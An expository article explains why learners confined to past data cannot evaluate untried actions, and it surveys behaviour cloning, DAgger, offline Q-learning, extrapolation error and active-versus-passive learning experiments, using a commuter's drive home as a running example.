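# Why a learner may need to test its own actions: the limits of learning from past data, and what exploration adds and costs

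## Learning from past data and learning by acting

Machine learning systems get evidence about the world in two ways. Some learn from an existing record, such as hospital files, driving logs or a body of text, and cannot add to it. Others act and learn from what follows. A record contains outcomes only for actions that somebody took, so a system that learns from the record alone may have to judge an action without direct evidence about it. A system that can act has the option of trying that action.

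Many fields prefer to learn from past data because trying new actions can be dangerous or expensive. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as areas where a system interacts with real patients, users or students, who are hard to simulate accurately. If an algorithm learns by experimenting in these areas, its early mistakes affect real people. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that collecting new data is also expensive or dangerous in robotics and autonomous driving.

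### The vocabulary, on a drive home

A commuter's drive home each evening can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the junction the car has reached, the hour and the traffic. An *action* is a turn the driver can make there. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here minus one for every minute on the road, so a higher total means a quicker trip. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. "Keep to the main road" and "toss a coin at every fork" are both policies. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one evening's drive, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in one such episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard names *agent* for whatever follows the policy and *environment* for everything the agent interacts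 with.

*Value* is the total reward to expect from a state, or from an action in a state, if the agent follows a given policy afterwards. If getting home from a bridge takes another 12 minutes on average under the main-road policy, the bridge has a value of −12 under it. If the lane takes 5 minutes and rejoins the main road 9 minutes from home, turning into it at the bridge has a value of −14, so the driver should stay on the main road.

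Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ as

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $d_0$ gives the chances of the possible starting states, $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ gives the chances of each next state, and $H$ is the horizon. The learner controls only $\pi$. But a change in $\pi$ also changes which states the car reaches, and a log made under one policy contains evidence about $T$ only where that policy went.

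### Samples and coverage

Ordinary statistical learning avoids this trouble by assuming *independent sampling*, which means that each case, in training and in later use, is drawn from the same distribution without regard to the others. This is the *training distribution*, the set of probabilities with which cases turn up in the training data. Jiang and Xie recall that under this assumption, for a classifier fixed in advance and $n$ test cases, the measured error rate lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, that margin is about 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 0.14 with a million. A case is *out of distribution* if it has little or no probability under the training distribution. The bound gives no guarantee for such cases, however large $n$ is.

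A decision-maker's policy affects which situations it meets and how often. The *logging policy* is the one that chose the actions in the log, and *coverage* is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that another policy would meet and take. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by dividing how often the new policy would visit each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the log, then taking the largest ratio. If a new policy would make 30% of its decisions in a situation that makes up 3% of the log, the ratio is 10, and their guarantee on the policy's estimated value needs about ten times as much data for the same precision. If the situation never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite.

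Three approaches to learning a policy differ in what they receive and in whether they may act:

| Approach | What the learner receives | What it tries to learn | May it act during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | States and the actions a demonstrator took in them | To predict the demonstrator's action | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | A fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states | A policy with high total reward | No |
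| Online reinforcement learning | The results of its own actions, as they come in | A policy with high total reward | Yes |

A policy cloned from a commuter keeps the commuter's bad habits along with the good ones, because it sees no rewards that would distinguish them. Its small copying errors can also take it to junctions the commuter never visited. Offline reinforcement learning can at least compare recorded outcomes. The line between offline and online learning is less sharp than it looks in the table, because many online methods also store old experience and keep learning from it. Levine and colleagues call a method offline if the dataset stays fixed during training and the policy acts only afterward.

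### One log, two worlds

The drive can be reduced to a single decision between the main road (option A) and the back lane (option B). The reward is 1 for getting home before six and 0 otherwise. The log contains 1,000 trips by A, of which 600 succeeded, and none by B. In one possible world, B succeeds 90% of the time, and in another it succeeds 10% of the time.

Write $p$ for A's success rate and $q$ for B's. The probability of the log is

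$$p^{600}(1-p)^{400}\times q^{0}(1-q)^{0},$$

and the factor for B equals 1 whatever $q$ is. Both worlds produce this log with the same probability. Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence, therefore leaves the odds between them exactly where they stood before anyone looked at the log. Ten million more trips by A would not move them.

Any procedure that chooses using only the log therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Always picking A loses 30 percentage points of success in the world where B is good, and always picking B loses 50 points in the world where B is bad. Picking B with probability 3/8 limits the expected loss to 18.75 points in either world, and no rule that uses only the log can guarantee a smaller loss. To do better, the learner needs to make an assumption about B or try it.

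Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove a closely related result for systems that make one decision per case and see only that decision's reward (*contextual bandits*). The standard way to score a new policy from such a log multiplies each recorded reward by a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the logging policy took it. In the driving example, every recorded action is A, so every weight for the policy "always B" is zero, and its score is zero whatever the lane is like. "Always A" scores 0.6 and wins. If the rewards are recoded as 0 for on time and −1 for late, the roads are unchanged, but "always A" now scores −0.4, so "always B" wins. They call the unlogged actions "blind spots" and show that, for some rewards, the policy this method picks can fall short of the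 best policy by the full range of the rewards times the largest probability that any candidate policy puts on blind spots, even with infinite data. Their theorem covers one family of methods, while the two-worlds argument is cruder but applies to every method.

### What an assumption can supply

The simplest solution is to forbid B. Sachdeva and colleagues consider this, as well as limiting how much weight a policy may put on unlogged actions. Both options keep the learner close to what the log contains. A third option they consider is extrapolating rewards for unlogged actions, which requires the learner to assume some connection between B and the roads it knows.

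It may assume similarity, meaning that cases which look alike turn out alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) starts from the same premise, that a log holds no information about rewards from actions never chosen, and then uses places where the logging policy picks different actions for neighbouring cases. Suppose the commuter always takes the main road when leaving before five and always the lane afterwards. No departure time has both actions, yet trips that start at 4:58 and at 5:02 make a fair comparison if nothing else about the traffic jumps at five. (Hidden differences between the two groups would spoil it.)

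Shared structure can extend estimates to actions that are missing from the data. Assume that travel time is a fixed number of minutes per kilometre plus a fixed number per traffic light. If a 10 km road with 2 lights takes 14 minutes and a 6 km road with 6 lights takes 18, then each kilometre takes 1 minute and each light adds 2, so an 8 km road with one light that nobody has driven should take 10. Jiang and Xie state the general condition for linear models like this one: the data must vary in every feature direction that the new policy uses, but need not contain the new state-action pairs. This condition can fail without any obvious sign. If every recorded road has exactly one light per kilometre and takes 3 minutes per kilometre, the log determines only the sum of the time per kilometre and the time per light, and the estimate for the new road could be anything from 3 to 24 minutes.

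Knowing the rules helps even more. A program that has the rules of chess can work out the position after a move that nobody has played, and a program with an accurate simulator can simulate an action to see its result. Jiang and Xie remark that reinforcement learning has historically been about this kind of computation, despite the word "learning" in its name.

Learners often generalise successfully beyond their data because assumptions like these are often nearly true. New photographs, sentences and journeys usually resemble old ones in at least some of the ways that matter. Levine and colleagues attribute much of machine learning's practical success in the decade before they wrote to learning from large existing datasets, in fields such as computer vision and speech recognition. When the assumption is wrong, though, the learner may get no warning. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement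 Learning*, removed every leftward move from a dataset and used it to train two methods to reach two goals. An existing method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal. A variant that lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data reached both. The dataset therefore held enough information for both tasks, and the existing method failed because it relied on its estimates for moves that were not in the data.

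### What a trial can supply

In the two-worlds case, a few trials are enough. Suppose the commuter takes the lane five times and concludes that B is good if at least three trips are on time. In either world, this rule gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. If B is bad, the commuter arrives on time an average of two and a half fewer times over the five trips than if they had taken A. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that learns about the logged actions from the log and uses live trials only for the others.

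The idea that a decision-maker should choose actions partly for what they reveal is much older than machine learning. Thompson (1933), writing about research planning in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended the use of data, "however meagre", to guide action that cannot wait for more. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered a player who chooses which of two coins of unknown bias to toss and wins a dollar for every head. His rule tosses each coin at preset, increasingly rare times and otherwise uses the coin with the better average so far. In the long run, its average winnings per toss match those of the better coin. Without the scheduled tosses, an unlucky start could make the player abandon the better coin for good. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) counts sequential experiments and these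 "multi-armed bandits" among the research areas that Robbins created. Control engineers met the same problem in machines with unknown characteristics. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced *dual control*, in which, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), each control signal has a probing part that helps identify the system and a cautious part that keeps it stable. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says dual control was new because it took into account the observations that an action would bring, whereas adaptive control considered only past observations. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives a controller that adds a random term to its input until it has sufficient data, and notes that nobody can study the effect of an input without activating it.

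### Three senses of "novel response", and two claims

People who doubt that a learner can go beyond its data often say that it cannot respond in a novel way, which can mean three different things.

One is a *known action in a new situation*, such as taking the main road on the first snowy evening. The difficulty depends on how the new situation relates to the old ones. Jeen trains agents on simulated bodies whose mass and damping are 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values, then tests them at 1.0 times, between the training values, and at 2.0 times, beyond them.

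Another is a *new combination of known actions*, such as the first half of Monday's route joined to the second half of Thursday's. Jeen describes how offline methods "stitch" pieces of recorded trajectories into a shorter path that no single trajectory contains. Past data can support good estimates for such a path. Suppose a route has 20 forks whose two branches rejoin before the next fork, and the commuter tosses a coin at each. Of the 1,048,576 possible routes, any given one has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 recorded trips. But each branch appears in the log about 500 times, so the learner can estimate the time for any route by adding the average times of its branches. This works if the time on a branch depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

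The last is an *action with no precedent*, which is option B when nothing connects B to the roads in the log.

Stitching counts against the *strong claim* that a learner confined to past data cannot produce novel responses. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further evidence against it, noting that a learner can beat the policy that made its data by picking out the good behaviour from a mixed record, although better results need not involve anything new. New actions are also easy to produce, since a program can output a steering angle that no driver ever used. The survey raises a more serious worry that if the data contain no high-reward regions, it may be impossible to learn a policy that finds them.

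The weaker claim is that such a learner cannot tell from the data whether its novel responses work. Whether this is true depends largely on whether the learner can check the assumption behind its estimate. It can test the sum of branch averages against held-out whole trips, and its estimates per kilometre and per light against a recorded road left out of the fit. But if a lane is unlike any road in the log, the learner has no data to test its estimate against.

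## How an imitator's own mistakes take it outside its data

Even without exploring on purpose, a learner can make a mistake that puts it in a situation its data doesn't cover. For example, a program that copies a human driver may drift left where the human never did, so the demonstrations contain no example of steering back.

Given the demonstrator's recorded states and actions as pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, behaviour cloning looks for the policy with the smallest average error on them,

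$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(s_i),a_i\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can represent and $\ell$ scores a mismatch, for instance 1 for a wrong action and 0 for the right one. The average runs over states that the demonstrator visited. Once the clone drives by itself it visits its own states, and the formula gives those no weight unless the demonstrator went there too.

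### How the errors add up

Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step while it is still on the demonstrator's path, and each step off the path costs 1. Let $H$ be the horizon. If the clone never gets back, a first mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and every later one, which is $H-t+1$ steps in all. The expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{eH^2}{2}\quad\text{when } eH \text{ is small.}$$

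If instead the clone recovers at once, each mistake costs a single step and the expected total is $eH$. With $e=0.001$ and $H=100$, the first case costs about 5 and the second costs 0.1. Both clones would score 99.9% on a test of recorded states. (The approximation breaks down on long tasks. At $H=1{,}000$ it gives 500, but the exact sum is about 368, because the cost cannot exceed the number of steps.)

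*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound of $eH^2$, twice the figure above. The bound is larger because $e$ there is only the average error rate over the episode, so all the mistakes might fall on the first step. The clone would then go wrong on that step with probability $eH=0.1$ and lose all 100 steps, for an expected loss of 10 steps.

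A mistake can be permanent because no action can undo it, as when a car drives off a cliff, or because the clone hasn't learned how to recover. A human who drifts towards the kerb easily steers away, but a clone may fail to do so only because no demonstration started near the kerb. In that case, adding demonstrations that start there would fix the problem.

### A car that keeps braking

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns from a human to stop at a yellow light. The human attends to pedestrians and the timing of the light. The car's inputs also include its own previous action, and in the demonstrations that action predicts the current one almost perfectly, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. So the car learns to repeat its previous action. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an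 input at the next step, and it brakes again.

An ordinary test misses this. In a made-up example where the human changes action on 2 steps in 100, the rule "do whatever you did last" is right 98% of the time on held-out demonstrations, where the last action is always the human's. But a car that follows the rule on its own never changes its action.

At least for the experiments they examined, where the learner could observe every relevant variable, Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, made worse by limited data or too narrow a set of policies. They disagree with other researchers, who had attributed the failures to the learner mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. They accept that causes hidden from the learner would be a separate problem that unlimited data would not solve.

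### Asking the expert about the learner's states

The natural remedy is to find out where the learner goes and collect demonstrations there. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy to copy it.
2. Let that policy run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
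4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation. The expert may also choose the actions for some of the early steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

How much this helps depends on how costly a single mistake is when a competent driver takes over right after it. The *recoverability parameter* measures this. In the notation of rewards,

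$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\Big(Q^{\star}_h\big(s,\pi^\star(s)\big)-Q^{\star}_h(s,a)\Big)_+,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the expert and $Q^{\star}_h(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and letting the expert continue. The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. If the worst wrong turn on the drive home adds two minutes, $\mu$ is 2. If a wrong turn can end in a river, $\mu$ is as large as the whole trip.

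To derive the guarantee, suppose the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then it worsens the result by at most $\mu$. Over $H$ steps the total is at most $\mu He$, where $e$ is now the error rate on the *learner's own* states. Behaviour cloning doesn't directly control that rate, whereas DAgger trains on those states. Ross and colleagues show that after roughly $\mu H$ rounds, under technical conditions on the loss, some policy in the sequence comes within a constant of this bound. With $\mu=1$, the bound for the example above is again about 0.1, plus that constant. With $\mu=H$, the expert's advice comes too late to help, and the bound again grows quadratically with $H$.

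They tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the steering. The learner was a simple linear controller whose input was a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Under behaviour cloning, more laps of human driving did not improve the learner's performance, because the laps were similar and contained hardly any recoveries. An earlier interactive method, which ends with a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger added about 1,000 data points per round, and its policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

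The expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies jumped. On stages around 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the final policies travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the planner took a share of the control that halved each round.

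On a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, the gain was small. A clone that had always seen the correct previous letter in training got 83.6% of characters right, and DAgger got 85.5%. In this task, a mistake changes the previous letter given as input for the next prediction but not the image of the next letter.

The learner acts throughout but receives no reward. Its actions only show which states it needs the expert to label with the right action. A human expert may find this labeling hard. Spencer and colleagues point out that people must give quick corrections without feeling the car respond to them, and they call this impractical in many settings.

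### When cloning alone is enough

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against pure behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is too gloomy under conditions that many theoretical papers assume anyway. They train with the *log loss*, which charges $\log(1/p)$ when the policy gave probability $p$ to the action the expert took. A probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. They assume that the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state and step) and that $\Pi$ contains the expert's exact policy. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

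$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest possible total reward. If each step pays up to 1, then $R=H$. For a million candidates, 100 steps and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to 1. Twice the horizon needs twice as many demonstrations, where the older analysis asked for four times as many.

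This linear growth also requires the policy to *share parameters* across steps, so that it is roughly one rule for the whole episode and $|\Pi|$ does not grow with $H$. Neural networks usually meet this condition.

The proof counts errors by trajectory instead of by step. If the expert and the clone start in the same state and get the same random draws, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the expert's runs as along the clone's. If they do disagree, the clone loses at most $R$. The chance of disagreement shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, however long the trajectories are, because maximum-likelihood training fits the distribution of whole trajectories.

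The earlier calculation still holds. A clone that errs on 0.1% of steps and cannot recover still loses about 5 steps in 100. The new result concerns how many demonstrations it takes to reduce the errors, and there it greatly narrows the gap between cloning and DAgger. Foster and colleagues also construct problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, including those that can query the expert during training, loses an amount proportional to $H/n$. This happens even though recovery is easy in these problems, with $\mu$ only 1. Without further assumptions, no online imitation method can improve on cloning on every problem.

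They checked the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated stick figure that learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. For each, they recorded an expert network for episodes of different lengths, from 50 steps up to several hundred, and trained a fresh network of the same design to copy it. They scaled the rewards so that long and short episodes were comparable. The shortfall hardly changed with length in Walker2d and even fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples. But the shortfall grew with length when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, and grew mildly in a toy driving game. This is probably because the expert's rule gets more complicated in longer versions of these two tasks, and a rough measure of the networks' complexity supports this explanation.

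This setting was generous, because the copy had the same architecture as the expert, so an exact copy was always possible. A car that learns from a human has different sensors and a different "brain", and may be unable to represent what the human does. If the best available policy still has a per-step error of $\varepsilon$, the classic form of cloning, which minimises the number of mismatches, can again lose up to about $H^2\varepsilon$ however many demonstrations it gets. The log loss does better only under a stricter measure of how close the best available policy comes to the expert. If the expert acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow quadratically again. Questioning the expert does not help there in general, though it does when the policy has a separate rule for each step.

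Spencer and colleagues had sorted imitation problems along similar lines. In their easy regime the learner can represent the expert. They found that the popular benchmarks of the time all fell into this regime, and that plain cloning did very well on them. In the hard regime the learner cannot represent the expert and may reach states the expert never visits, so it has to keep asking the expert. In the "Goldilocks" regime between the two, the learner still cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert's data include every state at least occasionally, so the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert did. This $C$ is the coverage ratio of the previous section, applied to states. Cloning's loss is then at most the smaller of $HC\mu e$ and $H^2e$, which is 1 rather than 10 if $C=10$, $\mu=1$ and the other numbers are as before. They also propose to remove the factor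 $C$ by giving the learner practice runs in an accurate simulator, measuring where it goes and adjusting the training loss to match, which requires no further questions to the expert.

Foster and colleagues construct a problem with a state that reveals which of two candidate policies the expert is following. The expert never goes there, so cloning learns nothing from it. Neither does DAgger, because its learner goes only where its attempts at imitation take it. An algorithm that deliberately steers to that state and asks the expert what to do there identifies the policy within a few episodes. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it separates two easily confused benefits of acting. A learner can find out where its mistakes lead, and it can go somewhere because of what it will learn there.

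### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Foster's proof requires the clone to match the expert exactly, which makes sense for moves in a board game. But a steering angle is a continuous number, so a clone that steers 10.01 degrees where the expert steered 10 counts as disagreeing. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that in such a problem, a learner with enough data can make its average error arbitrarily small and still have zero probability of matching the expert exactly.

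They then prove that the consequences can be far worse than quadratic. In some control problems, the error in use is at least about $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130. The expert in these problems is smooth and deterministic, and the system is strongly stable, in that the effects of a small push die away exponentially whether the expert or nobody is in control. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recorded runs, including offline reinforcement learning, provided that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and the method returns a *simple* policy. A simple policy responds smoothly to the present state, has no memory, and adds random noise, if any, that is the same in every state.

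Their one-dimensional example illustrates this. Let $x$ be the distance from the centre line, and let it evolve as $x_{t+1}=\xi\rho x_t+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the control, $\rho$ is, say, 1.1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert always sits exactly on the line, so its demonstrations never show a correction, and no number of them would reveal $\xi$. The clone starts 1 cm off. Near the line, any smooth policy without memory that stays put at the centre behaves like $u=kx$, so its error is multiplied each step by $|1.1+k|$ if $\xi=+1$ and by $|-1.1+k|$ if $\xi=-1$. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors is 1.1 or more, so for that value of $\xi$ the error is at least 117 cm after 50 steps. A policy with memory can avoid this by experimenting. It can apply no control for one step, infer $\xi$ from which side of the line it lands on, and cancel the error at the next step.

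This example is unstable without control. The main theorem again uses two systems, but these would settle down if the clone did nothing. Their experts behave identically in the demonstrations, yet any simple policy that closely copies the demonstrated behaviour makes one of the two systems unstable. In simulations of this construction, the clone's error in use rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random controls ended up doing better than every learned policy.

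The exceptions matter a good deal for robotics. Policies that commit to a *chunk* of several actions did not show exponential error in the simulations. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did better than ordinary cloning, apparently because their randomness can vary with the state. Both techniques were already popular, mostly for other reasons. Plain cloning also provably avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, for instance because random disturbances to its controls in effect made it explore.

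When the system can be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a harsher bound of $2^H$, up to a ceiling, with no restriction on the policy. The system must have enough dimensions, and the number needed grows slowly with the horizon. These are worst cases, and a typical robot task may not behave this way. But they show that low error on demonstrations does not guarantee low error in use, even for a system that looks well behaved.

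### Adding a reward for hard driving scenes

Most driving is dull, and a large log covers it well. The dangerous moments are rare, and cloning has little to go on there. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led from Waymo, the self-driving car company, combined imitation with rewards from simulated driving. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

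The first term is the reward the policy collects when it drives in the simulator, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second is the negative of the behaviour-cloning log loss on the human data $D$, weighted by $\lambda$. The policy learns from both terms in familiar scenes, but mainly from the reward in scenes unlike any in the data.

The reward could stay simple because the car learned ordinary driving from the human data. It penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, with a larger penalty the closer it gets. At 40 cm from another car, the penalty is 0.6.

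The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of which were used for training. A separate model, trained on human labels, estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near-miss if Waymo's planner drove it again. Lu and colleagues used these estimates to pick the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road at any point.

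On the hardest scenes, the combined method, BC-SAC, cut failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone, and had a reported 40% improvement over reinforcement learning alone. Imitation alone was already good in easy scenes that the data covered well. It got much worse when trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes, because it needs a lot of data to infer what drivers care about, while BC-SAC's performance held up. Reinforcement learning alone produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

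One comparison helps separate the effect of acting from the effect of the reward. MGAIL, an imitation method, also drives in the simulator as it learns, but it is trained only to resemble the human driver and gets no penalty for near-collisions. Its performance degraded substantially in the harder scenes, as plain cloning's did. So practice alone does not seem to account for the whole gain, although the methods differ in other ways too.

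The test favours the method trained on the reward, because the reward penalises nearly the same events that the test counts, although those are the events a passenger would want counted. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car, so the results are weak evidence about traffic in which people brake, swerve or take advantage of a cautious driver.

### Imitators that outplay their teachers

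The clones discussed so far do worse than the expert, but a clone can also do better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict moves from chess game transcripts. The model sometimes played better than every player in its data. They prove that *low-temperature sampling* can produce this effect, and support this with experiments.

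A model trained on many players learns a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ in a position. It then plays move $a$ with probability proportional to $p(a)^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the *temperature*. At $\tau=1$ it imitates the mixture of players, including their errors. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose that in every position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of eight worse moves, each 5% of the time. At $\tau=1$ the imitator is no better than the players. Setting $\tau=0.5$ squares each probability before rescaling, which gives the best move a weight of $0.6^2=0.36$ and the eight worse moves a combined weight of $8\times0.05^2=0.02$, so the imitator plays the best move about 95% of the time. Over 40 moves a human averages 16 errors and the imitator about 2. The low temperature works like a majority vote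 in every position, because the players' errors are spread over eight different moves while their correct choices are all the same move.

The vote can also combine specialists. If one player is strong in openings and another in endgames, the best move may win the vote in both phases, although neither player is reliable in both. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In experiments with simulated experts who each knew part of a body of facts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model surpass the experts.

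The same mechanism makes shared mistakes worse. If 60% of players fall for a trap and 40% find the right reply, an imitator at $\tau=0.5$ finds it only 31% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it never does. A vote also cannot select a move that nobody plays. The imitator cannot tell from the moves alone whether most players are right in a given position. Recorded results could help it tell, and offline reinforcement learning uses those results.

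## Choosing better actions from a fixed dataset without trying them

To learn from recorded results, many offline methods use *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. Suppose the log contains a step in which action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$. Q-learning then updates its estimate by

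$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The *target*, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, is the recorded reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. Because the target uses the best next action rather than the one the driver took, Q-learning can learn a good policy from the log of a mediocre one. But the target is partly an estimate itself (this is called *bootstrapping*), and the highest estimate may be for an action that the log doesn't contain.

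### How a maximum selects errors

Suppose a junction offers two ways home. The ring road takes 13 minutes. The other road reaches the bridge in 3 minutes, and from there the main road takes 12. The log has hundreds of trips on all of these. The back lane at the bridge would take 14 minutes, but nobody in the log took it, and the learner's neural network extrapolates from other roads to an estimate of 8. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the update gives

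$$Q(\text{junction},\text{to the bridge})=-3+\max(-12,\,-8)=-11.$$

The ring road has a value of −13, so the learner heads for the bridge, takes the lane and gets home in 17 minutes, 4 more than by the ring road. *Extrapolation error* is a wrong estimate of an action that is missing or rare in the data. Here it also distorts the estimate for the road to the bridge, even though the log covers that road very well.

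This can happen even when the network's estimates are right on average. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 3. The highest estimate belongs to the action the network overrates most, and it averages about 9.6. With a hundred actions, it averages about 12.5.

A learner that drives can correct this mistake. It takes the lane once, finds that it needs 14 minutes, and lowers the estimate to −14. The main road is now the best choice at the bridge, the value of going there falls to −15, and the learner switches to the ring road. The error has cost one slow evening. A learner with a fixed log can go through its data a thousand times without meeting the lane, so nothing pulls the estimate down. (Driving does not automatically correct the opposite error. If the lane really took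 8 minutes and the estimate were 14, a learner that always followed its estimates would never find out.)

### Two learners, one stream of data

Acting gives a learner more data, and also data about its own errors. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two effects by giving two learners the same data. An *active* agent plays an Atari game and learns from the results. A *passive* agent with the same design but different initial weights trains on the same batches in the same order, and plays only during tests.

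The idea comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two kittens so that both received the same visual input but only one steered. Only the kitten that steered learned to use its eyes properly. The parallel is loose because the passive kitten could not connect what it saw with its own movements, whereas the passive agent receives every action along with its result.

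Both agents used Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. It picks the next action with the current network but scores it with an older copy, which reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of estimated values. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent normally took but differed more for other actions. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

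A *forked* version of the experiment gave the passive agent a much better start. The researchers trained one agent normally and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. Although the copy started with a good policy, its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. A policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given situation produces little data about the others. Training adjusts the whole network, so the value estimates for those rare actions can change with little data to correct them. If one rises above the estimate for the usual action, the copy chooses that action instead.

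Bootstrapping seems to amplify the problem by spreading errors from one estimate to the next, but it doesn't seem to be the root cause. To test its role, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent's network. The overestimation went away, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Forked copies that learned to predict the total rewards in the data, without bootstrapping, also collapsed.

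The experiments suggest instead that the passive agent does worse because it has too little data about alternative actions and its network generalises wrongly from those data. When the active agent acted more randomly, the passive agent did better relative to it. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training as the explanation. The passive agent performed as well as the active agent when it used all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only the last layer itself.

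In another test, both agents played, and the second learned from a mixture of its partner's data and its own. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the mixture was its own data, and disappeared at 50%. The learner's own data replaced some of its partner's, so the gain probably came from seeing the results of its own errors.

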